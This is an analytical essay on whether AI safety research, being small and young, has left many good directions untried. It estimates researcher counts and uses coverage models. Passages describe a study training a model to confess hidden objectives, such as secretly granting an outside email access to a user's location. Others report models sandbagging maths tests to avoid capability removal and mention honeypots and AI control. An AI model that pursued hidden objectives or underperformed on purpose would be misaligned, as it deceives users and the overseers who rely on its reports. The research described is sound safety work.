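# Field size and youth as evidence of unexplored research directions

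## The argument from a small, young field

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence systems that pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and that keep doing so when nobody is checking. Technical AI safety is a wider field that includes alignment and the engineering that limits the damage if alignment fails, such as tests for dangerous abilities, monitoring during use and restrictions on what a system can access. Laws, treaties and company policy belong to AI governance, which is a separate subject.

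Technical AI safety is young, and it is small compared with the rest of machine learning. People looking for something new to work on often reason that so few researchers, working for so short a time, must have missed a good deal. On this view, someone with an idea that nobody seems to be pursuing need not worry much about the lack of prior work, since the most likely explanation is that nobody has got round to it. The inference may well be right, but it needs premises beyond the field's size and youth, and the people who use it seldom state them.

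### How its users put it

The shortest version of the argument comes from mechanistic interpretability, the part of the field that studies the numbers inside a neural network to work out how it produces its outputs. In *Getting Started in Mechanistic Interpretability*, the introductory page of the TransformerLens software library, Neel Nanda wrote that the subfield is "very young and small" and has many open problems, so there is plenty of low-hanging fruit and beginners can join easily. Nanda, who created the library and went on to run the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, also wrote that the standard answer to why no one has done a given thing yet is that there aren't enough people.

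The wording dates back to at least May 2024, when it appeared in the description of an earlier TransformerLens release. The library's 2026 README repeats it word for word. Repeating it is weak evidence that anybody has reconsidered it, because Nanda no longer maintains the library. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) introduced himself as a software engineer who had become the primary maintainer that February, and his announcement is about model support and renamed functions.

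Nanda made the same case at more length in 2022, in the introduction to *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, where he called the subfield "full of low-hanging fruit". He also listed specific problems and graded them by difficulty, from beginners' exercises of a few days to two weeks, through projects that might fill a two- or three-month internship, to ambitious ideas he had only sketched. The list is better evidence than an argument from head counts because readers can inspect each problem. But it is evidence about fairly small problems, since two hundred of them taking a few weeks each could all belong to a handful of larger lines of work that researchers already know about.

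In July 2024 Nanda added a note to the list saying that he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems. He noted that it lacked, for example, sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into a large number of separate features, only a few of them active at once. Newer lists exist, including *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which Nanda co-wrote. The TransformerLens README still points beginners to the old list.

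Nanda still holds about half of the view behind the list. In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he said that the subfield had only recently grown to a couple of hundred people and had a lot to do. But he also expected mechanistic interpretability to be "disproportionately oversubscribed" compared with other safety work, because its puzzles are so attractive and its teaching materials so good. He thought that someone with no special liking for it should probably go to a more neglected subfield, though he complained that people in AI safety get too caught up in neglectedness and forget how much a person's fit for the work matters. He added that teams can only hire so fast and mentors can only supervise so many people. This complicates the standard answer, because a subfield may lack experienced people and still have more applicants than it can use. *A Pragmatic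 Vision for Interpretability*, which his team published in December 2025, urged interpretability researchers to work on important and neglected problems outside the classic version of their subject.

He had also become less optimistic about the subfield's biggest goal, which was to understand nearly everything important inside a model. Four or five years earlier he had hoped this might be possible, but by 2025 he thought it had not worked out very well, although he still believed the attempt had been worthwhile and had produced useful tools. A subfield can therefore have many open, approachable problems even as the goal that motivated them comes to seem less attainable.

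AE Studio, a software consultancy that puts its consulting profits into an alignment research team, makes the broadest claim of the three. On the timeline of its earlier alignment page, it dates its "Neglected Approaches" approach to 2022. It says there that it entered the field partly because so few people were working on alignment, and that it believes the space of plausible research directions is vast and largely unexplored. On its current page, it still calls the space "vast and mostly unexplored" and adds that talent and funding concentrate on a handful of consensus agendas. Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, an entry in a catalogue of safety research, describes the aim as finding good but overlooked ideas and prototyping them.

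AE Studio uses this belief to recruit staff, collaborators and funders, so it has an interest in the belief being true. Its evidence is a survey in which fewer than one in ten alignment researchers expected current methods to solve alignment before artificial general intelligence arrives. That result is a reason to want other directions, but it doesn't show that good ones exist, because respondents who think the problem is nearly insoluble would have given the same answer.

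### Directions, attempts and coverage

Nanda counted problems and AE Studio counts approaches, and the argument's meaning depends on what is counted. Here the unit is the *research direction*, a line of work that could occupy a few people for a year or more, broader than a paper and narrower than a subfield. The example from here on is training models to report their own hidden goals.

An *attempt* is one serious try at one direction. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) made an attempt at this one in *Spilling the Beans*. They started from the observation that an auditor can ask a model what it is trying to do, but that models lie. They further trained GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. In half of these, the model gives a wrong answer and then admits it was wrong when the user asks whether it was true. In the other half, it answers correctly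 and confirms its answer. None of the conversations is about secret goals.

Then they tested whether the habit of confessing would carry over to tasks with a secret objective. They gave the model tasks of 20 to 150 turns, with instructions that included a second objective and an order to keep it confidential. In one task, the model had to plan a day trip for a user while secretly giving an outside email address permanent access to the user's location. When they questioned it afterwards, the untrained model denied having a secret objective every time. The trained model confessed reliably. Its detection score, which combines the share of hidden objectives caught with the share of confessions that were true, was 0.98 out of 1, up from 0 before training. Under follow-up questions, it revealed between 28 and 100 per cent of the objective's details, depending on the task.

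This is a strong result for one attempt, but it leaves most of the direction open. Li and colleagues placed every hidden objective in the model's written instructions. A model that had picked up its goal during training, the case that worries alignment researchers more, might respond quite differently to questioning. The trained model also carried out its secret objectives about as often as before. Calling a direction "tried" therefore means only that someone has made one serious attempt at it.

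A *good direction* is one that would produce results worth the effort if competent people pursued it. A direction can be good even if nobody knows it is, or if the first attempt fails. The *idea space* is the set of all directions that people could pursue with the knowledge and tools of a given time, whether or not anyone has thought of them. For example, nobody could have trained a model to confess its hidden goals before models could hold a conversation and conceal information in it, so earlier alignment research did not overlook this direction. *Coverage* is the share of the idea space that has been attempted at least once. Coverage of the good directions alone may be very different from coverage of the whole space.

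### The premises

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Few people have searched the idea space of AI alignment.
2. They have not searched for long.
3. The idea space is large compared with the effort they have spent.
4. They did not aim the search so well that it took the good directions first.
5. So many good directions remain untried.

TransformerLens gives (1) and (2), and hints at (3) by mentioning many open problems. AE Studio asserts (3) outright, and its complaint about consensus agendas is a partial argument for (4). Most people who repeat the argument in conversation give only (1) and (2).

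The first two premises do not establish the conclusion by themselves, because multiplying a field's size by its age gives only the amount of work done. If 100 people have worked in a field for four years, and each attempt takes one person two years, the field has made 200 attempts. What remains unexplored after those attempts depends on the idea space and on how the researchers chose what to try, as the following invented cases show.

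| Directions in the idea space | Good ones among them | Where the 200 attempts went | Good directions left untried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 30 | To every direction at least once | None |
| 10,000 | 100 | To the good directions first | None |
| 10,000 | 100 | To 200 different directions picked at random | About 98 |
| 10,000 | 3 | To 200 different directions picked at random | About 3 |

The field is equally small and young in all four rows. In the first, nothing is left to try, so premise (3) is false. In the second, thousands of directions are untouched but all of them are bad, so premise (4) is false. People who use the argument have the third row in mind.

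In the last row, all four premises are true but the conclusion still fails, because three is not many. Premise (3) has to cover the good directions as well as the whole space, so there must be many good directions compared with the number of attempts. AE Studio implicitly assumes this by using the word "plausible". A space of plausible directions already excludes the hopeless ones, so calling it vast assumes a large part of what the argument was supposed to establish.

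Premise (4) is the hardest to judge from outside. Researchers don't choose directions at random, and if they have any taste, they will already have tried a disproportionate share of the good ones. But their taste is fallible. In 2022 Nanda was as well placed as anyone to name the promising problems in his subfield, yet his list left out the tool to which the subfield soon devoted the most effort. Part of the explanation may be that the idea space had grown in the meantime. By July 2025 he considered the tool overrated, so if leaving it out was a mistake, the later enthusiasm for it was also partly mistaken.

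Two general claims about research weigh against the argument. First, ideas get harder to find as a field matures, because people take the easiest and best ones first. Second, small fields tend to converge on a few agendas (directions that already have a name, advocates and published work). If researchers chose those agendas through sound shared judgement, the directions they left unexplored are less promising than their number suggests.

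### What the conclusion covers

People often conclude more from the argument than it supports, even when it succeeds. The easiest claim to support is "Many directions are untried". It requires only the first three premises and holds in three of the four invented fields, including one where the remaining directions are worthless. The conclusion in (5), "Many good directions are untried", also requires premise (4) and a plentiful supply of good directions.

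It does not follow that a particular untried direction is good. In the third row of the table, the field has missed 98 of its 100 good directions, but those 98 are among 9,800 untried ones. Someone who picks an untried direction there without further information has a one per cent chance of picking a good one.

People ask why no one has done *this* yet with a particular project in mind, so it is easy to take the standard answer, "There aren't enough people", as support for that project. The answer is a good reply to the worry that others have looked at the project and dropped it for a reason. If the reply is correct, the lack of work on the project counts less against it, but this is not evidence in the project's favour.

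AE Studio's strategy is more careful here because it requires no confidence in any single direction. It describes its work as taking many shots on goal, each with perhaps only a small chance of being the approach that matters. If fifty approaches each had an independent 2 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one would work would be about 64 per cent. If each had a 0.02 per cent chance, the combined chance would be only about 1 per cent, and AE Studio cannot determine from the field's small size which figure is nearer the truth. Independence is also doubtful, since the approaches could share an assumption and fail together.

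Evidence about a single research direction has to come from the direction itself. Before Li and colleagues ran their experiment, one could have said that few people had looked into training models to confess and that the field was young. Neither point indicates whether a model that learns to admit a wrong answer about school chemistry will also admit that it is passing on a user's location.

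## How many people have searched, and for how long

Nobody keeps a register of AI safety researchers, so the first two premises of the argument depend on estimates. Recent estimates range from about 600 people to several thousand, and much of the difference comes from disagreement over who belongs to the field.

### Counting people

Stephen McAleese counted the people working in AI safety in 2022 and again in 2025. In reply to the online question *what happened to the only 400 people work in ai safety*, he gave his 2025 count as 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. An FTE is one full-time worker or several part-time workers who add up to one. The technical figure comes from a list of 68 active organisations with about 620 FTEs in total, including 50 at the UK government's AI Security Institute, 40 at Anthropic and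 30 at Google DeepMind. The best-fitting curve for the list shows technical FTEs growing by 21 per cent a year since 2010.

McAleese found the organisations with Google searches and an AI research tool. He then looked at each one's staff page, LinkedIn entries and publications, and estimated its FTEs by intuition. A corrected version of the list, with 604 FTEs at 67 organisations, differs little from the original.

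The more serious problem is that the list's method excludes many people who work on safety. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group on the list, objected that McAleese had counted only the staff of organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. Many academics work on safety, some of them full time, without using the label. The list also includes only one group in China, at Peking University, and omits many others, even some that do use the label. The researcher put the Center's own technical staff at about 18, where McAleese had 10. Some staff of safety organisations do other work, which causes overcounting, but the researcher expected the undercounting to be larger. McAleese accepted that his figure was a proxy, and he had already suspected that the number of academics in the field was growing faster than the number of people at new organisations.

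Another reader noticed that each of McAleese's revisions had raised his estimates for earlier years, because he kept finding people who had already been working in the field for some time. The reader estimated that if the pattern continues, the true figure for 2025 would be 50 to 100 per cent higher than McAleese's count, or between about 930 and 1,240.

An older estimate shows how much the count depends on whether academics are included. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023), written for 80,000 Hours, estimated 400 FTEs, about three quarters of them technical, with a 90 per cent interval from 200 to 1,000. It excluded people still training for the field, and engineers whose systems might help safety research but had some other main purpose. Hilton averaged three calculations of technical FTEs. One used a public database of organisations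 and gave a mean of 196, one adapted McAleese's 2022 count and gave 267, and one adapted an estimate by Gavin Leech that also included a share of academic computer science and gave 580. The highest result was about three times the lowest, even though Hilton did all the work in about two days and used the same rules throughout.

80,000 Hours now estimates, in *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, that "a few thousand people" work on major AI risks. It calls the total of 1,100 a probable undercount, for the same reason as the researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The higher estimate includes people in governance and policy, and people whose main concern is something other than AI systems seeking power for themselves. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, February 2026) repeated the estimate without narrowing it down.

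Judging from the organisations he knows, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, is "pretty confident it's thousands rather than tens of thousands" of people working on misalignment alone. He says 80,000 Hours has commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster, a person with an unusually good forecasting record, but has not published them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of writing about hiring in the field, calls for someone to publish a reasonably reliable head count for 2026.

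80,000 Hours' estimate rose from 300 researchers in 2022 to 400 in January 2023 and a few thousand today, but not all of this increase is growth in the field. Hilton attributed the rise from 300 to 400 to a better estimate rather than a notable change in the number of researchers. Some of the later jump must also come from a wider definition.

### From head counts to researcher-years

The argument depends on search effort, the total amount of work people have already put into trying directions. A head count gives only the present rate of work, so calculating the total also requires knowing how fast the field reached its present size.

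If a field grows by 21 per cent a year, its head count was 83 per cent of today's a year ago, 68 per cent two years ago, and so on. If that growth is continuous, the total researcher-years to date are 1/ln 1.21, or about 5.25, times the present head count, where ln is the natural logarithm. McAleese's 620 FTEs therefore imply about 3,250 researcher-years since the field began (620 × 5.25).

The table repeats the calculation under other assumptions. The 28 per cent growth rate comes from McAleese's earlier model. The 50 per cent rate is invented, to show what the result would be if a field of 3,000 people had reached that size quickly.

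| Technical FTEs in 2025 | Yearly growth | Researcher-years so far | Share of 2025 head count added after 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 620 | 21% | 3,250 | 61% |
| 620 | 28% | 2,500 | 71% |
| 3,000 | 21% | 15,700 | 61% |
| 3,000 | 50% | 7,400 | 87% |

Of two fields the same size, the one that grew faster has less accumulated work, because more of its people are recent arrivals. So five times as many people need not mean five times as much searching. If most of the 3,000 people arrived in the last few years, the total is only a little more than double the first row's.

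Even the highest of these totals is modest. The Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees according to 80,000 Hours. By McAleese's count, they do about as many person-years of work in one year as people have done on technical AI safety in the field's whole history. By the highest estimate in the table, they would take about five years to match the field's total.

The estimate of 3,250 researcher-years relies on McAleese's assumption that every organisation had its present staff from the day it opened. Google DeepMind therefore counts as 30 safety researchers in every year since 2010, or 450 researcher-years, and he agrees that this is too high for the early years. Someone who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people researching existential risk from AI, while the model gives about 50. Adding up the list organisation by organisation gives between 2,900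 and 3,600 researcher-years, depending on how the founding year is counted, so the formula fits the list well. But if each organisation grew steadily from nothing to its present size, the total would be only about half that. Including the missing academics would raise the total, and nobody has measured which error is larger.

Either way, most of the work is recent. At 21 per cent growth, half of the field's researcher-years fall within the last 3.6 years. The 61 per cent in the table is a minimum for the organisations on the list, because backdating their present staff makes growth look slower than it was. Almost four in five of the 620 work at organisations that opened in 2021 or later, although some will have moved from older ones.

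The researchers are new as well. In early 2024 AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, most of whom it reached through a post on the forum LessWrong. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that roughly 40 per cent of them had been involved for two years or more. If an attempt at a direction takes two researcher-years, as in the invented examples earlier, most of these people had not yet had time to finish one alone.

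However, the field is not especially young in calendar years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the oldest organisation on McAleese's list, dates from 2000. Premise (2), that people have not searched for long, is true of the typical researcher and the typical researcher-year, but much less true of the few people who have thought about alignment for two decades. There has been plenty of time for someone to think of an idea that needs only one person and a notebook, but very little time to find one that needs forty people and a large computing budget.

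### Papers and their authors

Conference papers show the work of academics whom staff lists leave out. The three main machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted 55,794 papers between 2019 and mid-2026. A language model classified every paper by its title and abstract, and put 2,328 of them under AI safety.

| Year | Accepted safety papers | Share of all accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
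| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 8.3% |

Three quarters of the papers date from 2025 and 2026. Growth in the conferences explains part of the rise, but the share of safety papers also rose more than twentyfold. Anyone who formed their impression of the field's size when the TransformerLens wording was written did so before most of the field's conference papers existed.

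Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, found a similar trend in a wider set of ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Safety rose from 0.5 per cent of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025. Those shares work out to about 35 papers in 2020 and nearly 1,300 in 2025. Silva criticises AI safety for crowding out research on racial harm, and so has no stake in showing that the field is either neglected or thriving.

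Most of the growth has come from outside the dedicated safety organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had a known safety organisation, training programme or funder behind them. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers with available full text did. The number of papers with such backing therefore grew thirtyfold, while the number without it grew from four to about 800. This is good evidence for the objection that staff lists miss a large part of the field.

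These figures are weaker evidence about how much larger the field really is. They leave out the reports, blog posts and workshop papers in which safety organisations publish much of their work. Redwood Research has a whole team working on AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm, yet only nine of the 2,328 papers deal with it. Some of the growth may also come from a change in vocabulary, with researchers now calling a paper safety research when they would once have called it robustness research.

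Counting authors is another way to check the field's size. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They selected papers on safety or ethics by keyword, then used a language model to check the selection. They found 9,634 people who had written on safety but not ethics, about fifteen times McAleese's technical head count, even though data from the 2025 editions of NeurIPS and ICML were not yet available.

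Only 1,233 of these people had two or more papers in the set, so few are safety researchers in any lasting sense. Another 2,328 people with at least two papers had used keywords from both safety and ethics, so between about 1,200 and 3,600 repeat authors had some interest in safety. That range fits Todd's "thousands" fairly well. It also depends on a generous definition of safety, since Roytburg and Miller found 2,874 purely safety papers, compared with Silva's 2,182, even though Roytburg and Miller's set lacked two of the largest conferences of 2025.

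People who worked on safety only briefly still add to the search. If each of the 9,634 people spent three months on it, they put in about 2,400 researcher-years, three quarters of the total that McAleese's count implies. Some of them also work at the organisations on his list, so adding the two figures would count some work twice. The combined total could plausibly be 5,000 researcher-years, but 50,000 would be surprising.

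### The people about to arrive

The field could soon grow faster than any of these curves suggest. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* gives a forecast of 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026 from research fellowships, where newcomers do a project under a mentor. That is three or four times the number of technical staff on McAleese's list.

Some of the 2026 fellowship graduates won't be new to the field, and some will leave it. Christopher Clay looked at the profiles of more than 600 people from nine fellowships and found that over 10 per cent had gone on to do another fellowship, so adding up graduates counts some people twice. MATS, one of the best-known programmes, reports that 80 per cent of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. Clay's data suggest a similar rate elsewhere, but *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* treats it with caution, particularly for short or remote programmes.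 If 80 per cent of the 2026 graduates did stay, they would add 1,600 to 2,000 people in one year. Organisations that employ a few hundred technical staff between them could hardly hire that many, so the rate will probably fall.

Organisations will also struggle to supervise the fellows, most of whom are junior. The same review describes a shortage of experienced researchers so severe that organisations select for people who can contribute with little guidance. If a fellowship lasts three months, 2,000 fellows put in 500 researcher-years, about 80% of what McAleese's 620 FTEs put in each year. But a serious attempt takes two researcher-years in the worked examples, eight times as long as one fellowship. Unless somebody continues the fellows' work, all that effort could produce few serious attempts.

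### Work that older fields have already done

Counts of a field's researchers start when the field gets a name, and by then other people may have worked on its problems for decades. AI safety has borrowed from several older subjects, as the list of technical approaches from 80,000 Hours shows. One approach on the list is Guaranteed Safe AI, which uses formal methods to prove that a model will behave as intended under certain conditions. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for showing that a program meets its specification, and engineers used them on computer chips and railway signalling long before anyone applied them to language models. Another is the honeypot, a trap such as a fake password or a dummy file that raises an alarm if an AI system touches it. Security specialists had long set the same trap for human intruders.

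When someone adopts a method from an older field, the earlier results about it still apply, including the discouraging ones. People who verify software learned early that a proof is only as good as the specification, and that writing down what a system should do can be harder than proving that it does it. An AI safety researcher who takes up verification without knowing this history may believe the direction is unexplored, even though people in another field worked on it long ago.

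Old attempts do not settle the matter either. A proof technique that works on a few thousand lines of code may be useless for a neural network with billions of parameters that no person wrote, or may need to be completely reinvented. It seems fair to count the older work as a partial attempt. How much it counts depends on whether the researchers stopped because of a problem with the idea or with their equipment.

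AI ethics, which studies harms such as discrimination and unaccountable decisions, is closer to AI safety. Roytburg and Miller point out that ethics researchers work on transparency while safety researchers work on interpretability, and that both are trying to deal with models whose inner workings nobody can see. Accountability and scalable oversight (the supervision of systems too capable for a person to check directly) also overlap. The ethics literature is as large as the safety literature, with 2,959 purely ethics papers in their data. Yet more than four in five collaborations stay within one field, and 5 per cent of the papers provide over 85 per cent of the connections between the two. Communities that seldom write together can easily try the same thing under different names, or each may assume that the other is already working on it.

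The totals above exclude this inherited work. It can't sensibly be measured in researcher-years, because that would require deciding how much of control theory or economics was about AI alignment before AI alignment existed. Because of this inherited work, a person has to search for a direction under the names other fields would have given it before concluding that nobody has tried it.

### AI systems as searchers

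A researcher-year is also becoming a less stable unit. Safety research already relies heavily on AI, as 80,000 Hours notes, and a person with good tools can try more in a year than they could in 2020. Qureshi mentions a senior Google engineer who reported that Claude Code, a programming tool from Anthropic, took an hour to prototype a system whose design her team had been exploring for a year. This is one engineer's account, and a prototype is far from a finished system, but the effect on search effort could be considerable even if the gains are confined to programming. Suppose half of a researcher's time goes on building things and AI tools cut the building time by 90 per cent. Each attempt then takes 55 per cent as long as before, so the same number of researchers can make about 1.8 times as many attempts.

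The larger change would come if AI systems chose and pursued research directions themselves. Qureshi cites estimates that developers could run from thousands to hundreds of millions of copies at once of a future AI able to replace a human engineer. Even the low end of that range is comparable to the size of the whole field today. If such systems did competent alignment research, premise (1) would stop being true within months, and anyone choosing a two-year project would have to consider whether the direction would still be neglected when it ended.

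Copies of one model are a poor substitute for many people if the aim is to explore widely. A thousand human newcomers bring different educations and obsessions, whereas a thousand copies have had identical training and, given similar instructions, may well keep returning to the same few proposals. If they do, multiplying copies by hours would greatly overstate the number of directions they had tried, although their work might still be valuable where the direction is clear and there are many experiments to run.

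The AI systems doing safety research may also not always try their hardest. 80,000 Hours cites evidence from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, that some leading models underperformed on maths tests when they had reason to think that a good score would lead to their maths ability being removed. If a model did the same while running an experiment on detecting hidden goals, the experiment would fail, and researchers might count the direction as tried when nobody had seriously attempted it.

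## From search effort to coverage of the idea space

McAleese's staff count implies about 3,250 researcher-years of technical AI safety research so far, or roughly 1,600 attempts if each takes two researcher-years. Estimating how much of the idea space remains untried requires a model of how researchers choose directions, the simplest being that they choose at random.

### Random search

Suppose there are D directions and researchers make n attempts, each time picking a direction at random without knowing what anyone else has picked. Each attempt has a 1/D chance of landing on any particular direction and a 1 − 1/D chance of missing it. Since the attempts are independent, the chance that they all miss it is (1 − 1/D)^n, which for large D is almost exactly e^(−n/D). The same chance applies to every direction, so e^(−n/D) is also the expected share of the idea space that remains untried.

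The share of directions left untried depends only on the ratio of attempts to directions. When the two are equal, 37 per cent of directions remain untried, because many attempts repeat earlier ones. The results for 1,600 attempts are as follows.

| Directions (D) | Attempts per direction (n/D) | Share untried | Number untried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.2 | 4% | 20 |
| 5,000 | 0.32 | 73% | 3,600 |
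| 50,000 | 0.032 | 97% | 48,400 |

The same field has nearly exhausted its idea space in the first row and barely started in the last, so the field's size doesn't show how much is unexplored unless D is known. If D is about 2,300, 1,600 attempts leave half the directions untried. On these assumptions, the claim that alignment researchers have left most of their idea space unexplored implies that it holds more than 2,300 directions.

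Researchers do look at what others have done, but avoiding repetition makes little difference when D is large. If all 1,600 attempts had gone to different directions, 68 per cent of 5,000 directions would remain untried instead of 73 per cent. Researchers who cluster on popular agendas leave more directions untried than the formula predicts.

### How many directions there might be

People who think the idea space is vast can point to how many ways existing ideas can be combined. A hundred building blocks, such as training methods, monitoring tools and kinds of misbehaviour to detect, form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. If every triple were a research direction, 1,600 attempts would leave 99 per cent untried.

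Most triples are not research directions, though. Many combine unrelated blocks. Others are near-duplicates, since each pair appears in 98 triples and the third block often adds nothing. If one triple in ten were a real and distinct direction, there would be about 16,000 directions, and 91 per cent of them would be untried. If only one in a hundred were, there would be about 1,600, and the untried share would fall to 37 per cent. The combinatorial estimate of D therefore still depends on a guess about how many combinations are worth counting.

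Kornish and Ulrich (2011), in *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, estimated the sizes of five idea spaces from 1,368 ideas proposed by five groups of students on innovation and product development courses. The ideas were for things like new classroom technologies or business ventures, and each student typically submitted five without seeing anyone else's. The method comes from wildlife ecology, where someone who keeps catching and releasing the same few fish can infer that the lake holds few. If people draw n ideas from a pool of T equally likely ones, the expected number of different ideas is T(1 − e^(−n/T)), the same coverage formula as before. Kornish and Ulrich counted the different ideas and solved for T. The classroom group produced 311 ideas, 271 of them different, which gives a pool of about 1,100. Estimates for the other four pools ranged from about 2,050 to 2,750, with wide margins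 of error. Allowing some ideas to be likelier than others raised the estimates only slightly.

The estimates depend much more on what counts as the same idea. The figures above treat two ideas as the same if at least 70 per cent of the raters who saw both called them identical or nearly so. With a threshold of 50 per cent, Kornish and Ulrich found 216 different ideas in the classroom group, which by their formula implies a pool of about 400. This modest change in the definition shrinks the estimated space by nearly two thirds. Kornish and Ulrich acknowledge that the number of ideas is infinite in one sense, because someone can always alter a detail. A finite count therefore requires deciding which differences to ignore.

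Kornish and Ulrich's idea pools also depend on who generates the ideas. T is the number of ideas that an unlimited supply of *similar* students would eventually produce, and they note that schoolchildren asked to invent surgical instruments would draw on a different pool from surgeons. The idea space of AI alignment, as defined here, includes directions that nobody has thought of, so it may be much larger than the pool that people with the field's usual training would draw on. Their figures don't apply to alignment in any case, because a student can describe a classroom gadget in a few sentences, while a research direction can occupy several people for a year.

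How finely someone divides the directions matters less if the effort allowed for each attempt changes to match. Training models to report their own hidden goals counts here as one direction, but one could split it into four, by whether the goal comes from instructions or from training and whether the model learns from examples or from rewards. Splitting every direction this way would raise D from 5,000 to 20,000. If each smaller direction took half a researcher-year to try instead of two, the same total effort would cover 6,400 attempts, and the untried share would still be 73 per cent. Listing directions as finely as a table of triples would, while still allowing two researcher-years for each, would overstate the untried share.

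### Aim

Researchers try to choose directions that will work, so modeling their search as random underestimates how often they find good ones. Their *aim* is how many times more likely they are to try a good direction than a bad one. An aim of 1 is random search.

Suppose an idea space has 5,000 directions, 500 of them good, and researchers make 1,600 attempts. If x is the average number of attempts at each bad direction, an aim of 10 means that each good direction receives 10x attempts on average. The attempts must add up to 1,600, so 4,500x + 500 × 10x = 1,600, which makes x about 0.168. Each good direction therefore receives about 1.68 attempts, and the share of good directions that nobody tries is e^(−1.68), or 18.6 per cent, which is 93 of the 500. The table gives the same calculation for other values.

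| Aim | Attempts per bad direction | Attempts per good direction | Good directions untried | All directions untried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 363 | 3,631 |
| 10 | 0.168 | 1.68 | 93 | 3,895 |
| 50 | 0.054 | 2.71 | 33 | 4,296 |

Better aim moves attempts from bad directions to good ones without adding any, so the total must stay fixed. Multiplying blind search's 0.32 attempts per direction by ten for the good directions alone would bring the total to 3,040 attempts, nearly twice as many as the field has made. The resulting estimate, that only 20 good directions remain, is therefore too low.

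The last two columns show opposite trends. A field with better aim leaves more of its idea space untouched, because its researchers return to the good directions and ignore the rest. Counting untried directions would therefore make the third field look the most neglected of the three, although it has missed the fewest good ones.

Premise (4), that researchers did not aim well enough to take the good directions first, therefore matters as much as the size of the field. Researchers searching blindly would need about 8,400 attempts, or nearly 17,000 researcher-years, to get down to 93 untried good directions. An aim of 10 reduces the number of untried good directions here as much as making the field's history five times larger would.

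Kornish and Ulrich offer a little indirect evidence that people's search for ideas is somewhat directed toward good ones. Ideas that resembled many others in the same group tended to receive higher ratings, and the most unusual ideas were not generally the most valuable. If research is similar, popular directions are popular partly because they are good. However, the participants supplied the ratings, and people with the same tastes would both propose similar ideas and rate them highly. Kornish and Ulrich defend the ratings by citing earlier work in which such judgements correlated well with whether people intended to buy the product. Research directions have no comparable quick check.

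### Attempts that fail

The calculation so far assumes that trying a good direction is enough to show that it is good. In practice, researchers may use too weak a model, design the experiment badly or run out of time, and then report that the direction doesn't work.

Suppose an attempt reveals a good direction's worth only 30 per cent of the time. With an aim of 10, each good direction receives 1.68 attempts on average, so it receives about 0.51 *revealing* attempts. The share with none is e^(−0.51), or about 60 per cent, which leaves 302 of the 500 good directions unrecognised. Researchers have never tried 93 of these and have tried the other 209 at least once without recognising their worth.

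Continental drift was in this position for decades. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) recalls that geophysicists in the 1920s and 1930s appeared to have shown that the forces needed to move continents were impossibly large. A few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on Alfred Wegener's theory anyway. Kitcher thinks science benefited from their persistence, even if the evidence at the time made it unreasonable for any one of them to believe the theory.

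Avoiding directions that somebody has already tried makes this problem worse. It can improve a field's coverage while reducing the number of good directions the field recognises. If researchers with the same aim of 10 never repeated a direction, their 1,600 attempts would leave about 28 good directions untried, compared with 93 before. But about 358 good directions would remain unrecognised, compared with 302 before, because nobody would retry a good direction after a failed first attempt.

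For a researcher choosing what to work on, a good direction that others have tried badly may be as good an opening as one that nobody has tried. The argument from a field's small size and youth leaves out these directions, which in this example outnumber the untried good ones by more than two to one. But they are harder to spot, because a good direction that was tried badly looks much like a bad one from outside.

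### Models of scientists who watch each other

The calculations above assume that researchers choose directions independently, except in the case where they never repeat one. Philosophers of science have built models in which scientists respond to what others are doing, and these models are relevant to both aim and coverage.

In Kitcher's model, chemists want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build physical models. Everyone agrees that crystallography is more likely to succeed, so every chemist uses it, and in Kitcher's story they are still working on the problem. The community would have done better to put some people on the less promising method.

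He gives a method's chance of success with n workers as p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the highest chance the method can reach and k measures how quickly it responds to extra workers. The curve has the same shape as coverage under random search, with each additional person contributing less than the last. To take invented numbers, suppose there are 100 chemists, the two methods can reach 60 and 20 per cent, and k is 0.2 for both. If everyone uses the better method, the community has a 60 per cent chance of success. Kitcher's formula for the best split puts about 53 chemists on the better method and 47 on the other, which raises the chance to 80 per cent. (He assumes for simplicity that the two methods cannot both succeed.)

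Kitcher also found that selfish scientists can come close to the best split without a planner. If each chemist wants only to win the prize for the discovery, some will leave the crowded method because its users share their chance of winning. In the example, the chemists settle at 75 and 25, and the community's chance of success is still just under 80 per cent. This works less well for methods that need a critical mass, because a lone chemist who switches achieves almost nothing. Everyone may then stay with the first method until the head of a laboratory moves a whole group at once.

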